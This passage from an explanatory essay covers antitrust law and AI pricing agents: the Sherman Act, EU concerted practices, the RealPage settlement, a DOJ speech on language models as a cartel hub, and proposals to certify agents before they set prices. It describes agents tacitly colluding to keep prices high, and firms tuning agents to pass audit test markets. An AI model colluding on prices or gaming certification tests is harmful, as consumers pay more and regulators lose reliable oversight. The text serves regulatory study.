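US and EU cartel law mainly targets cooperation between firms, which high prices alone do not prove. Section 1 of the US Sherman Act requires an agreement. Hartline and colleagues note that liability depends on overt communication in many jurisdictions, including the US, and that collusion without such communication is not illegal under current legal theory. If two sellers' agents independently learn to avoid price wars, there may be no agreement to prosecute.

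Article 101 of the EU's founding treaty goes somewhat further by also prohibiting concerted practices, in which firms knowingly cooperate without a formal agreement. But the EU's Court of Justice allows each firm to adapt to its competitors' existing and expected conduct. In its 1993 *Wood Pulp* judgment, the Court held that parallel behaviour proves a concerted practice only if there is no other plausible explanation. This caution is partly practical, because a court can hardly order a firm to ignore its rivals' prices when competition requires it to respond to them.

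Shared private data is a clearer target for authorities. The US Justice Department alleged that RealPage's software, which recommends rents to landlords, relied on nonpublic information from competing landlords and included features that limited rent decreases. Under a settlement that the department filed in November 2025, the software may no longer use competitors' nonpublic data when it calculates a rent, and may train on such data only if it is at least a year old. RealPage must also stop collecting nonpublic data through market surveys and accept a court-appointed monitor. MLex's *RealPage settlement with US DOJ, states gets final approval* (2026) reports that a court approved the settlement in May 2026, although the article's summary describes the approval as preliminary.

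The case also covers landlords. Mealey's *Final Judgment Entered As To LivCor In Rental Market Software Antitrust Dispute* (2026) reports that a judge issued a final consent judgment against one of them, LivCor. In a related judgment, the Justice Department treats an asking price as public if the landlord gives it to ordinary prospective renters. These remedies therefore restrict the exchange of private data but leave agents free to monitor posted prices.

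In *Old Crime, New Code*, a May 2026 speech, Daniel Glad, the Justice Department's head of criminal antitrust enforcement, applied the same reasoning to language models. In his example, two competitors feed nonpublic data into the same pricing model and follow its recommendations. If each understood that its data would shape the other's recommendations, the model could serve as the hub of a cartel. Glad added that this concern is more than hypothetical because most AI providers train on users' inputs by default. He said the intent lies in the human decision to contribute to such a system and rely on it.

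This theory still requires an agreement among the competitors, and courts have differed on whether plaintiffs adequately alleged one. According to Glad, a Seattle court allowed a price-fixing claim involving the software company Yardi to proceed in December 2024, while courts dismissed two cases about hotel pricing software mainly because the plaintiffs had not alleged an agreement among the hotels. Glad said he was not previewing a theory for bringing charges. His example does not cover agents that merely watch each other's posted prices. He advised firms to find out what data enters their pricing tools and where the results go. The department's guidance on compliance programmes has included questions about AI pricing tools since November 2024.

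Some US states have gone further. Since January 2026, California has expressly prohibited firms from using or distributing a shared pricing algorithm as part of a conspiracy to restrain trade, and from coercing others to adopt the algorithm's recommendations. It has also made antitrust complaints easier to bring. The conspiracy provision still requires coordination between firms, so it does not outlaw tacit collusion. New York's law, in force since December 2025, applies only to rental housing and bars landlords from setting rents on the recommendation of software that pools several landlords' data.

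### Certifying agents before they set prices

Authorities could instead require agents to pass a test before they make market decisions. Hartline and colleagues list several ways to do this. A regulator could define non-collusive behaviour formally and demand a mathematical proof that an algorithm meets the definition. It could run every algorithm through the same set of test markets. Or it could require a "pricing wrapper", a program that monitors the algorithm and keeps its regret low.

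A formal proof is unrealistic for today's language models because nobody can derive their behaviour from their weights. A wrapper is more practical because it does not depend on how the model works. It would have to keep calibrated regret low, though, since sellers with low external regret can still keep prices high.

Standard test markets would resemble the behavioural audit, and a firm could tune its agent to pass them. The regulator should therefore vary the markets and keep some secret. A certificate would also have to specify the model version, prompt, memory and data feed, and expire when any of them changes. Even an agent that showed no collusion in 20 independent runs could still collude in up to 14 percent of such markets, at 95 percent confidence. To bring that limit below 1 percent, the regulator would need about 300 runs with no collusion.
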